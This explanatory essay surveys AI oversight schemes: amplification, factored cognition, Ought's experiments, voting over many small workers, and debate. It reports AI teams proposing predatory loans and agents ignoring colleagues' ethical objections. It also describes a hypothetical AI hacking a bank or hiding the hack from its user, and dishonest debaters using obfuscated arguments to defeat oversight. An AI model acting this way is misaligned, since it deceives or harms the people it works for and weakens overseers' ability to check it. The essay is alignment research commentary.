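Lowering them by a factor of 1,000 takes about seven million tests. Each test takes a person a day, so this comes to about 19,000 years of human thought. Yudkowsky doubled the number of tests to allow for dishonest predictors that survived by luck.

Christiano suspected that a cleverer method would need only a small, fixed number of tests for each bad predictor. But he had become pessimistic about large collections of predictors, and preferred methods for inspecting models and verifying their behavior. He agreed that a scheme a million times slower than its competitors would be useless, and thought even one ten times slower would almost certainly fail.

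### Inexact imitation

Developers could settle for a less exact copy, which a less powerful system might be able to produce. It is unclear how quickly the safety guarantee would then weaken. Yudkowsky thought this depended on how the copy differed from the original.

| How the copy differs from the person | Yudkowsky's assessment |
|---|---|
| Its outputs are numerically close to the person's | The guarantee disappears quickly, because a clever system could hide something harmful in small differences |
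| It is the same person with an IQ five points lower, and nothing else has changed | The guarantee remains fairly good |
| People can't tell it apart from the person | There is no guarantee against any harm that people can't detect |

The last row matters most in practice because it describes what developers get if they train a model until its work looks human. Its standard of human-likeness also gives the least support to the argument from human-like steps, because it concerns only how a step looks.

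Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible, and said his scheme didn't depend on it. He planned instead to deal with the X-and-only-X problem by using informed oversight to catch harmful side effects, and by searching for situations in which the model might behave especially badly, or for proof that it wouldn't. He thought both were hard problems but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic. He wrote that he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if Yudkowsky could convince him that either was impossible.

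He expected imperfect copies to make plenty of mistakes. He wanted every copying error to be the kind in the table's middle row, which makes the copies less competent without giving them harmful goals. Imitation alone doesn't ensure this, so the scheme's safety would come mainly from the overseers and the tests.

Yudkowsky often argues that training can produce a system with goals its designers never intended. He compares it to natural selection, which favoured humans who spread their genes but produced people with hundreds of other goals. Christiano thought the comparison showed that the problem exists but not how hard it is to solve. No one was steering natural selection to prevent this outcome, whereas developers can test a model in situations where the intended goal and other possible goals lead to different behaviour. He also thought that before anyone trains an extremely intelligent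 system, they will have one almost as intelligent to oversee the training. He thought Yudkowsky tended to assume a huge gap in intelligence between the overseer and the model.

By the end of the exchange, Christiano had accepted most of the difficulties as legitimate, though he disagreed with how Yudkowsky described Christiano's current views. He argued that other approaches to alignment would face many of the same problems. Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme couldn't produce a powerful aligned AI unless its builders already had one. He still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use, because he thought ideas that directly addressed part of the problem were rare.

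### What small pieces leave out

Yudkowsky's workers can't understand the whole problem because it is too difficult for them. Wei Dai (2018) argued in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that workers who see only small pieces of a task may also lose the judgement they already have.

Smaller pieces make it harder for an attacker to corrupt a worker. But, as with translation, people can use much of what they know only when they see something whole. Wei Dai pointed out that splitting up a task is itself such a skill. Doing it well means working out what the request means, understanding the user, and balancing the request against the user's values and need to stay in control. People can't fully explain how they do any of this.

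Christiano had accepted that his method would lose some abilities. He proposed replacing the original human overseer with an "impoverished overseer" who could respond only to the billion most common queries. Wei Dai thought such an overseer would take requests too literally and often miss that a sentence had more than one meaning. He imagined asking an AI system to make some money and finding that it had hacked into a bank, because it didn't know this was against the user's morals.

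The system could try to learn what it lacks from people outside it. Wei Dai thought the problem would come up again when it consulted them. The system might corrupt people by showing them large amounts of material, and then learn from their corrupted judgement, but it wouldn't learn enough if it showed them only small pieces.

Christiano replied that the bank hack was a failure of competence. It would have been a failure of corrigibility if the system had hidden the hack because it expected the user to object. He hoped to start with agents that were free of such behaviour and let them get better at understanding people as amplification made them more capable. Wei Dai had taken corrigibility to mean more than this. Christiano's essay *Corrigibility* defines it to include helping people make better decisions and clarify their preferences, which seems to require understanding them well. Christiano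 explained that he meant helping to the best of the system's abilities. Wei Dai added a note about the different usage to his post, and Christiano called the post a reasonable but not decisive objection to his best guess about how amplification could work.

The distinction answers part of the objection, since an assistant that makes honest mistakes is easier to correct than one that hides them. But even avoiding harmful aims requires some context. Christiano said the system should never ask for the fastest way to make the user some toast without also asking about the drawbacks of that method. He also said a worker that finds itself planning to make sure "this meddlesome human" can't stop it should notice that the step is bad. A worker can notice this only if its piece of the task includes who the human is and what the step is for.

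Wei Dai also objected that if the pieces are so small that workers can't use their own judgement, they are just carrying out an algorithm, and developers might as well write it as an ordinary computer program. Christiano answered that people can do more than hand-written code even with small inputs, and that amplification could make a very slow algorithm fast enough to compete. These are good reasons to use the method, but if the workers are only following instructions, their good character does little to make the system safe. Its safety depends instead on whether the instructions are good.

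A commenter suggested that the pieces might be made small enough to keep harmful aims out yet large enough for the system to do useful work, but wasn't sure that such a size exists.

### The search for a narrower premise

The Turing machine example disproves the claim that every system made of aligned parts is aligned. In the comments on his own post, Wei Dai asked Christiano whether he hoped that alignment plus some unknown property X would survive amplification even though alignment alone doesn't. Christiano replied that developers could either strengthen the property that each round must preserve or change how the agents work together.

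The counterexample doesn't rule out either approach. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay noted that real companies achieve things no single employee could, and that their behaviour is usually only moderately misaligned. The commenter thought this was because executives have a rough idea of the whole operation and middle managers watch for serious problems within their departments. So X might be that someone understands each important plan well enough to stop it. This works for companies because their plans are simple enough for executives to follow in outline. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether it would work for an invention like Hessian-free optimisation.

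In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 business tasks to single AI models and to teams of models with different roles, such as web research and financial projections. In each task, making more money conflicted with behaving ethically. One task was to find ways for a regional bank to earn more from consumer loans. Claude Opus 4.1 working alone refused to target the most profitable customers, because this would be predatory lending. A team of copies of the same model proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans that would refinance automatically. On scales from 0 to 1, the single model scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

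The teams scored higher on business and lower on ethics in all 12 tasks. In the software tasks, agents solved separate parts of the problem, and none kept track of the ethical goal for the whole system. In the consulting tasks, some agents ignored emails from colleagues who raised ethical concerns, or left those colleagues out of later conversations.

Shen and colleagues chose tasks that tempt a business to behave badly, so the results don't show how often teams go wrong in ordinary work. The gap was also much smaller for one model, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. Changing how the teams were organized, such as making them flat or hierarchical, made little difference unless the researchers also changed the share of agents with adversarial prompts.

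The experiment supports Wei Dai's point more than Yudkowsky's. The agents were capable of seeing what was wrong with the loan scheme, since the same model had refused to propose it when working alone. They lacked a view of the whole task, or colleagues who would listen. Developers might fix that by giving every agent the full context and someone to report concerns to. Neither change would help workers who couldn't understand the plan even after reading all of it.

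Christiano expected to make progress on that harder case. He thought there was a good chance that people could learn to split a task like inventing Hessian-free optimisation into tiny pieces without becoming human transistors, and he hoped for good demonstrations within one or two years. Two years later, a reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked whether the demonstrations had appeared, and Christiano replied that he didn't think so. He said work on easier questions, including some physics problems, was making reasonable progress, but much more slowly than he had hoped.

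## Experiments in splitting a problem among many workers

Part of the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky is testable. Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people can split hard thinking into small parts and hand them to workers who each see little of the whole. The non-profit Ought started experiments in 2018 to find out whether workers "who don't know the big picture" could answer difficult questions (Ought 2018).

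The hypothesis is about ability rather than safety. A group might solve every problem it receives and still do harm, as the accounts clerks did. But iterated amplification depends on the hypothesis, because developers who get poor results from splitting problems into small pieces will have a strong incentive to build their systems another way.

### Relay programming

From September to November 2018, Ought had programmers solve puzzles in relay. Each player worked for ten minutes and then left, passing the code and a shared document of notes to someone new to the problem. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that take both an insight and a working program (Goldhaber and Evans, *Solving Math Problems by Relay*). One is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. There are about 190 million, too many to list by hand. Goldhaber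 and Evans estimated that one of their players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve a problem alone.

The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four, but few of the problems got much attention. In its progress report that December, Ought (2018) counted 281 turns, or about seven turns (70 minutes) per problem. Someone working alone might need that long for a hard problem, even without having to read anyone else's notes. Many of the chains probably stopped too early to show whether a relay could have succeeded.

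Some chains came close. Thirteen turns on a problem called A Scoop of Blancmange produced an answer that was off by one part in a hundred million. The longest chain had 41 players, who made good progress on a different problem but never got the right answer because one line of code was wrong. The bug remained until the last player's turn. Ten minutes wasn't enough to read the problem, follow a long program and find the fault.

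A participant later recalled that the notes sometimes ran to ten pages with no clear next step, and reading them used up the whole turn. The participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a small, complete task. For example, one problem needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which a programmer could write in ten minutes without understanding anything else. Finding a bug was harder to hand over, because it often required understanding both the problem and the program.

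Ought drew only modest conclusions. Some players couldn't have solved the puzzles alone, so splitting the work was not clearly the cause of the failures. Most were strangers who had played only a few times, and players needed several attempts to learn to set up the work for the next person instead of rushing ahead. Goldhaber and Evans concluded that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone, but they hadn't rigorously compared the two.

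### Trees of questions

Ought also ran experiments that looked more like Christiano's tree. Participants used a web application in which anyone who received a question could pose smaller questions for others to answer. Ought held seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. In most sessions, they answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, and had 90 seconds for each piece of work.

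One person can answer such a question in five to ten minutes. The tree needed at least one to two hours, so the groups finished only a few. Ought believed the groups could have solved many or all of the questions with more time. It also suspected that the 90-second limit made people frantic, and it came to prefer limiting how much each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters.

To save time, Ought added people it called oracles, who had the full text and no time limit. The oracles answered the parts of a problem that others could obviously have split further, and the ordinary participants worked on the doubtful parts. The results therefore depended on someone's judgement about which parts were easy to split. In its progress report, Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

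In March 2019, Ought stopped asking groups to solve problems and began asking them to judge other people's solutions. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the change. Checking a completed Sudoku is easier than solving one. If experts can already produce good answers, a tree of workers doesn't need to produce them again. Any interesting task had also turned out to need an enormous tree.

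In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album, but could read no more than 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer and the other tried to trick the judge with a plausible wrong one. The judge could ask up to six questions. Both experts answered each question, and another judge with the same reading limit decided which reply was honest, asking further questions if necessary. The experts could mislead the judges in many ways, but couldn't misquote the review.

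By October 2019, Ought hadn't shown that this worked reliably. It had expected players to discover good strategies by trying to win, but many of their strategies were useful only under this game's rules. The trees were still too big. One took more than two months of work by 22 people, who asked 42 smaller questions and never settled the original one. Ought then changed the rules so that the two experts chose a single branch to explore and accepted each other's answers everywhere else.

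Ought also tried to get GPT-2, an early language model, to split questions into simpler ones. For example, to estimate how many cells are in a tiny frog, the model should generate questions about the volume of the frog and the volume of a cell, then divide the answers. On numerical questions like this, its splits matched the human ones 15% of the time. Current models are far more capable, so that figure is mainly of historical interest.

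### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought's most carefully measured experiment, reported in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), dropped live questioning. Experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about each, such as that the film takes a progressive view of relations between men and women. Each claim was either very probably true or very probably false. The expert then built the best case for the claim from smaller claims and short quotations, and another expert chose quotations that undermined the case.

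Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely its conclusion was, given the evidence for that step. At least four people judged each step. Ought accepted a claim only if every step supporting it passed. This is close to a direct test of whether people can check a whole argument by checking its parts.

| What the judges saw | Claims accepted | True claims among them | True claims rejected | Overall accuracy |
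|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 | 2 | 23 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 11 | 9 | 16 | 65% |
| Separate steps, from quotations to smaller claims to the main claim | 11 | 10 | 14 | 69% |

Judging separate steps did better than rejecting every claim, which would have been right about half the time. It let through only one false claim, but it rejected more than half of the true ones. Its advantage over judging quotations alone is too small to show that the extra layer of steps made a difference.

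Even these figures overstate how well the step-by-step method worked. Ought chose how to combine the judges' estimates after seeing the data, and other reasonable choices lowered the method's accuracy to 59% or 55%. The judges disagreed widely about the same steps. The people who wrote the claims worked for Ought and knew the purpose of the experiment. Ought listed these problems itself and called the method brittle.

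The mistakes are more informative than the scores. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. It was supported by two real quotations from a reviewer, who called them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". But the reviewer was describing immature adults, and elsewhere mentioned that one of them had graduated from college. A careful judge who saw only the two quotations would have had good reason to accept the step.

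In another case, the claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims were that the film was political, that the reviewer discussed its politics and that the reviewer was excited to see the film spread. None of them established that the politics were the reason for the excitement. In fact, the reviewer admired the film's artistic treatment of history. The expert on the other side could answer only with quotations, and no quotation could show that this link was missing.

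Ought examined the nine false claims accepted under a looser standard. It found that judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of them, and that eight also had steps that were too complicated. Smaller steps might fix the complexity, but they could make missing evidence easier to overlook, because someone has to notice what the pieces leave out when they are combined.

True claims could fail for a related reason. One reviewer's paragraph about a woman's run of bad days made clear that the film was good, though no single sentence said so. A judge who sees only short quotations can't find praise that depends on the whole paragraph. Ought expected larger trees to help by giving experts more room to explain such passages.

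After this report, Ought turned to forecasting and then to Elicit, a research assistant that finds and summarises academic papers. Its experiments had shown that people can catch some bad arguments this way, but not that the method improves as arguments get longer, which a scheme for supervising very capable systems would need.

### Companies as evidence

Some sceptics thought Ought's results were predictable, because companies have been trying to split up thinking for a long time. Most employees sincerely want to help, but their organisations still duplicate work and misunderstand what customers want. A business owner and a lawyer who draft a contract together usually produce a worse one than an owner who also knows the law. Plenty of people would pay for a reliable way to fix this, but nobody has found one that works in general.

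Engineers give similar examples. Ten people can design a better device than any one of them could, but they do this by teaching each other until their knowledge overlaps. The best solution to a problem with a laser may be to change the software, and only someone who understands both will think of it. Replacing the ten with a hundred people who each spend a tenth of the time would make such discoveries less likely.

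Defenders of factored cognition reply that copies of an AI model can share a single aim, so they avoid the office politics that Christiano and colleagues mentioned. Copies are also easier to organise, because developers who use the same model for every role have to teach it a procedure only once. A company has to train every new employee in its procedures, which limits how elaborate those procedures can be.

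But workers who share the same aims still need to exchange information. Early in the Covid pandemic, the residents of one shared house spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do. They trusted each other to be honest, but it was hard to compare one person's wish to see a friend with everyone else's risk. They eventually agreed that anyone could do anything, as long as they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus, and the arguments largely stopped. The main difficulty had been making that comparison, rather than conflicting interests, so a group of perfectly cooperative copies could face it too.

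The relay experiment doesn't settle this disagreement. One defender had predicted before the games began that a hard problem would take more than 50 times as long in ten-minute turns, so the poor results surprised neither side. Ought also chose difficult tests on purpose, and 103 volunteers spread over 40 problems are a poor substitute for the enormous trees Christiano had in mind.

Everyone agrees that people can split some kinds of work well, as they do on production lines and in markets where many suppliers sell interchangeable parts. The main question is how general this is. A plan to solve an entire large problem by splitting it could fail if even one important part can't be split, but splitting can be useful for particular jobs without being nearly that general.

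### Summarising books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise books in stages. A fixed procedure cut the book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the whole book. People could judge the model's work on a single passage without reading the whole book.

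The final summaries were usually sensible, and a few were as good as summaries written by people, but on average they were clearly worse. Many read like lists of events, with little sense of how one led to another or what the book was about.

The model summarised early chapters without access to later ones, which helps explain this. In a murder mystery, it may reasonably leave out an early remark about a broken clock that identifies the killer 200 pages later. Every later summary then lacks that detail, and a person who compares the early summary with its chapter finds nothing wrong. The model in the 2018 amplification experiment didn't have this problem, because its rules for splitting a question always kept the information needed to answer it.

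### A million moves without a mistake

The most impressive demonstration of splitting so far uses a task where very little information can be lost between workers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 10 disks need 1,023 moves and 20 disks need 1,048,575.

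A short computer program can solve the puzzle, but Meyerson and colleagues wanted to see how long language models could carry on a task without making a mistake. When leading models of the time had to write out the whole solution, they did well with five or six disks but failed almost completely as the number of disks rose.

Small error rates are enough to explain such failures. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 100 steps of a 100-step problem right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a million steps, the probability is less than one in 10⁴⁰⁰⁰.

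Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate worker. Each worker was a new call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model from OpenAI, and received the current position, the previous move and the strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move hadn't involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The worker returned its move and the new position, and both went to the next worker.

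Several workers attempted each move independently, and the system accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other. The system threw away replies that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were often signs of confusion. In one discarded reply, the model misread the position, found three legal moves where there should have been one, and repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of space. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

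### How voting keeps errors down

Voting stops when one answer is k votes ahead. This rule is simple enough to analyse exactly if we assume that each worker gives the right answer with probability p and, pessimistically, that all the wrong workers give the same wrong answer.

Take any sequence of votes that ends in a win for the right answer. It has exactly k more right votes than wrong ones. Now swap every right vote for a wrong one and every wrong vote for a right one. The new sequence ends in a win for the wrong answer, and its probability is ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times that of the original. Every winning sequence has one such partner, so the same ratio holds between the total chance of a wrong result and the total chance of a right one. A step therefore comes out right with probability

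1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

and s steps all come out right with probability

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

Meyerson and colleagues reach the same formula from the theory of gambling. For workers who are right 99% of the time, it gives these results:

| Votes ahead needed to win (k) | Chance that a step comes out wrong | Chance that a million steps all come out right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
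| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

A single extra vote turns probable failure into near-certain success, because raising k by one divides the error rate by about 99. Even very long tasks therefore need only a few more votes, and six would be enough for a billion steps. Meyerson and colleagues needed only three because their workers made mistakes on only about one move in a thousand. At that rate, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of finishing their puzzle without an error.

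This method works only if the pieces are small. A worker that gets each move right 99% of the time gets 1,000 in a row right about once in 23,000 attempts. If each worker had to supply 1,000 moves, it would take a very long time to get even a few matching correct answers. According to the formula, this would cost more than 10,000 times as much as voting on single moves.

Small pieces had the opposite effect in Ought's relay, where players spent their turns trying to work out what had happened before. The difference is that a new worker on the Towers of Hanoi only needs to know the position of the disks and the last move, which fit in a few lines however many moves came before. A half-written program or a film review has no such short description.

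### What voting cannot correct

The formula assumes that errors are independent, and Meyerson and colleagues checked whether they were. When they ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 moves, no move was wrong both times. In the full run, though, some moves turned out to be much harder than others for no obvious reason. Before the system discarded suspicious replies, the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than chance would predict.

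One move needed 18 rounds of voting before the right answer won. The workers who got it wrong read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one. They chose the same illegal move but wrote down the resulting position in two different ways, so their votes counted as different answers.

If a misunderstanding is common enough, voting makes an error more likely. Suppose only 40% of workers get a step right and the others all give the same wrong answer. With k = 3, the right answer wins 23% of the time, and with k = 10 it wins less than 2% of the time. One such step among a million would be enough to make the final result wrong.

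Missing context can easily cause errors of this kind. If every judge of the claim about high-school activists sees the same two misleading quotations, adding more judges won't help. They could all reason well and still agree on the wrong answer, because none of them sees the part of the review that would correct them. The judges would need different information.

Meyerson and colleagues could measure the error rate in advance because they knew the correct answer to every step. They also supplied the strategy, so the workers only had to carry it out. The researchers describe finding a strategy as a separate problem, and ask whether there are important tasks that nobody can split into small enough steps.

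They took a first step towards that problem with multiplication. One group of workers proposed ways to split a calculation into two simpler ones, and another group voted on the proposals. The system repeated this until the calculations were small, solved them, and voted again on how to combine the results. It multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and got about 95% of six-digit problems right. Here the workers had to choose how to split the task themselves, but multiplication is unusually orderly and its answers are easy to check with a calculator.

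*Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025), which appeared a month later, also uses the Towers of Hanoi, for similar reasons. The puzzle gives a precise record of errors. A move counts as an error if it breaks the rules or leaves the disks as they were, and the system may take any legal route to the end. A system could therefore move the smallest disk back and forth forever without making an error. The researchers can tell that such a system has failed because they also know what the finished puzzle should look like.

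Most plans that matter have no such picture of the finished result. Suppose a thief wants to hide a large stolen sum by making a million small transfers between bank accounts. Each worker receives the latest balances, the previous transfer and a rule for choosing the next one. The workers vote, and the system discards any confused replies. The voting would make the thief's plan more reliable, because every transfer would follow the instructions and no money would be lost.

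Meyerson and colleagues nevertheless argue that splitting tasks this finely could have major safety benefits. A worker with a narrow job can see and affect very little, so developers can isolate it and inspect what it does. Workers who act independently have less opportunity to conspire. Small models may also be less prone to the harmful behavior that researchers have seen in more powerful ones.

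Some of these benefits are plausible for the system Meyerson and colleagues built. An auditor can check any move in moments. A worker would have very little room to hide a message to a later one, because its reply has to be a valid move and position, and has to match other workers' replies to win the vote. A task that required long written answers would leave much more room. But they measured only whether the moves were right, not whether any of these protections would stop a system from doing harm.

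The purpose of the method also limits the argument from small models. Meyerson and colleagues hope that large numbers of simple workers will eventually provide the benefits of superintelligence without a single superintelligent model. If they are right, the whole system can be strong even though each worker is weak. The narrow view that keeps a worker from plotting also keeps it from objecting. A worker that sees only two balances and a rule has no reason to refuse to help hide stolen money, whereas a model that sees the whole scheme might refuse, as Claude Opus 4.1 refused to propose predatory loans when it worked alone.

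## Debate: arguments whose every step looks right

The judges in Ought's experiments often went wrong because the steps they saw left out something important. In debate, the judge hears from two models that see the whole problem, and each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training models this way in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most useful true information. Training rewards each model only for winning. When one model disputes a claim, the other has to defend it with smaller claims, until the dispute concerns a single step that the judge can check. The method depends on the hypothesis that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

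One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose one model, Alice, claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are only six. She has to give a count for each half of the range. Since her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, and the other model, Bob, chooses which one to dispute.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count for each half | Half that Bob disputes |
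|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 4 in 1 to 8, 3 in 9 to 16 | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 2 in 9 to 12, 1 in 13 to 16 | 9 to 12 |
| 9 to 12 | 1 in 9 to 10, 1 in 11 to 12 | 9 to 10 |
| 9 to 10 | 9 is prime, 10 is not | 9 |

The judge checks that Alice's counts add up, sees that 9 is 3 × 3 and rules against her. A range of a million numbers would take only 20 rounds.

The judge has checked one number and drawn a conclusion about all 16, which is another inference from a human-sized part to the whole. This inference has some support, because Bob looked for a false count and had a strong incentive to point one out. Only the argument that the judge sees has to consist of human-like steps. Irving and colleagues left the models' own reasoning unrestricted so that debate could compete with less careful ways of training AI.

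They also proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can make only quick checks can settle a huge range of problems, including which player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on moves. But they assumed the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob, for example, could find the wrong half of Alice's range only because he could count the primes himself.

### The physics debates

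*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people served as both debaters and judges. Two debaters argued about a physics problem, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The problems involved icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The judges were online workers who had answered five reasoning questions correctly and at least one easy physics question incorrectly. They could follow an argument but were unlikely to solve the problem themselves.

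The dishonest debaters found many weaknesses in the rules. Some avoided giving precise answers, so Barnes and Christiano made both sides state explicit claims and objections. Some gave a false impression using only true claims, so the rules let the honest debater dispute whether the claims supported the answer. Others used ambiguous words and later chose whichever meaning suited them. If the debater were a model, its opponent could ask a saved copy of it what it had meant. A person can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the ambiguous statement answered instead.

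One tactic still worked after all these changes. A dishonest debater could build a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument, and as far as they could tell, they could construct one for every physics question they studied. The honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong but couldn't tell which branch of the argument contained the mistake.

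Honest arguments could look much like dishonest ones. One about icebergs had more than 20 claims when only one branch had reached something simple enough to judge. In other honest arguments, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect. They hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the dishonest arguments, so some may have been easier to refute than they seemed.

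Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to find its factors. A computer test can quickly show that a number has factors without finding them. The honest debater runs this test on RSA-2048 and proves that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it, so it has no prime factors. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest debater who could always tell which one to dispute would be able to factor RSA-2048.

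The honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test works. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than checking a short proof. They were more worried about the physics arguments, where they saw no such obvious difference.

### How to hide a flaw

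Barnes and Christiano describe a general way to defend a false answer. The debater chooses a smaller claim that would support the answer and that has about a 50% chance of being true even though the answer is wrong. They then argue for that claim in the same way, and so on. Eventually, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false claims to support almost anything.

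The recipe is easiest to see in formal logic. Write A → F for "if A, then F", which is false only when A is true and F is false. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that neither side knows to be true or false, and makes two claims:

- A
- A → F

The claims A and A → F together imply F, which is false. If A is false, only the first claim is false, and if A is true, only the second is. So exactly one of them is false, but nobody knows which.

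The debater can split each claim again. To support A, for example, the debater picks another unknown statement B and claims both B → A and (B → A) → A. If A is true, both claims are true, and if A is false, exactly one is false. Splitting A → F in the same way gives four claims. Exactly one is false, and it is equally likely to be any of the four. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims and still only one is false.

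### One false step in a thousand

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can't find the flaw, so the best they can do is pick a step at random for a judge who never makes mistakes to check. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that this step is the false one. Otherwise, the judge finds a sound step and has no reason to reject the conclusion. Even after 1,000 debates, each with a new random choice, there is a 37% chance that nobody has found the flaw.

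A determined debater might be able to go through 1,000 steps one by one. But the dishonest debater chooses the argument's length, and ten more rounds of splitting would produce over a million steps.

Training models on the results of these debates would barely discourage them from lying. A model with a sound argument would win every time, but one whose argument contained a false step would still win 99.9% of the time. If the judge also misjudged 1% of steps, the honest model would lose 1.0% of its debates and the dishonest model 1.1%. Telling those rates apart reliably would take well over 100,000 debates.

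Extra checks are much more useful when a false argument has to contain many flaws. If the conclusion could be false only when at least 100 of the 1,000 steps were wrong, 44 random checks would expose a false argument 99% of the time. If one wrong step were enough, the same checks would find it 4.4% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search, or robust enough that a few mistakes wouldn't change the conclusion. They thought there were many important decisions that neither kind of argument could justify, and that iterated amplification has the same problem.

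Obfuscated arguments are worse than ordinary mistakes because someone can select them. A shopkeeper adding up a year of receipts makes mistakes by chance, and adding the columns again will usually reveal them. A dishonest debater can write many arguments for the same false conclusion, search each one for its flaw, and use one where the search fails. The judge will then see that argument, even if only one bad argument in a thousand hides its flaw this well. An equally capable opponent will probably fail to find the flaw too.

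Training that rewards winning will favour arguments that opponents can't refute, even if the model doesn't plan any of this. Having several judges vote won't help, because each judge is right about the step they check.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob reads all of it and can point to one step he thinks is wrong. The judge checks that step. Bob wins if it is wrong, and otherwise Alice wins.

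With 1,000 steps, Bob can go through the argument, predict what a person would think of each step and stop at the false one. He exposes the flaw in every debate, and the judge still checks only one step. The dishonest debater in the RSA-2048 example couldn't finish writing the argument, because showing that the number has no factors below a large X, one division at a time, would take far more steps than any computer could produce.

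Their theorem covers any question that someone could settle by following a fixed procedure and consulting human judgement. If the procedure takes T steps, the honest side can always win with an amount of computation that grows only slightly faster than T. The judge needs a fixed number of human judgements, however large T is. This holds even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. The debate is "doubly efficient" because it limits both the computation the honest side needs and the human judgements the judge needs.

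People don't always agree, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose a researcher wants to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if close to 75% of them find the flaw. The honest side wins at least 60% of such debates, so repeating the debate and taking the majority result gives a reliable verdict.

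This version works well only if small errors can't add up to a different answer. If the probability of each human judgement changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must change by less than Kδ, for some number K that isn't too large. The number of people the judge has to ask grows with K². In a procedure of T steps where every step matters, K can be as large as T, and the debate then saves no human effort. Even when K = 1, settling one disputed step takes millions of human judgements with the constants in the published protocol.

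Both versions also require a complete argument that people could check and that Alice has time to write. This rules out a lot of what experts know. Barnes and Christiano pointed out that experts can often be 90% confident of an answer without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the same difficulty for AI. A computation may be short in a form that a model can check but impossibly long in a form that a person can check. The debaters can then explore only part of the long version, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

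Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that the models can predict human judgements very accurately. They leave open what happens if those judgements are wrong on some questions.

### Betting on where the flaw is

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to keep debates short without requiring Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true and says how these probabilities depend on one another. Alice picks one claim and bets that Bob's probability is too high or too low. She then splits that claim, and the debate continues until a person judges a single small claim.

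In each round, Alice scores points if Bob's estimates for the new claims don't fit his previous estimate and she predicted the direction of the error. She loses points if she got the direction wrong. The person's judgement settles the last bet.

Suppose Alice presents her 1,000 steps all at once. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 99.9% chance of being true. If Alice picks a step at random and bets that Bob's estimate is too low, she gains 0.001 points when the step is true and loses 0.999 when it is false. Her average gain is:

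0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0

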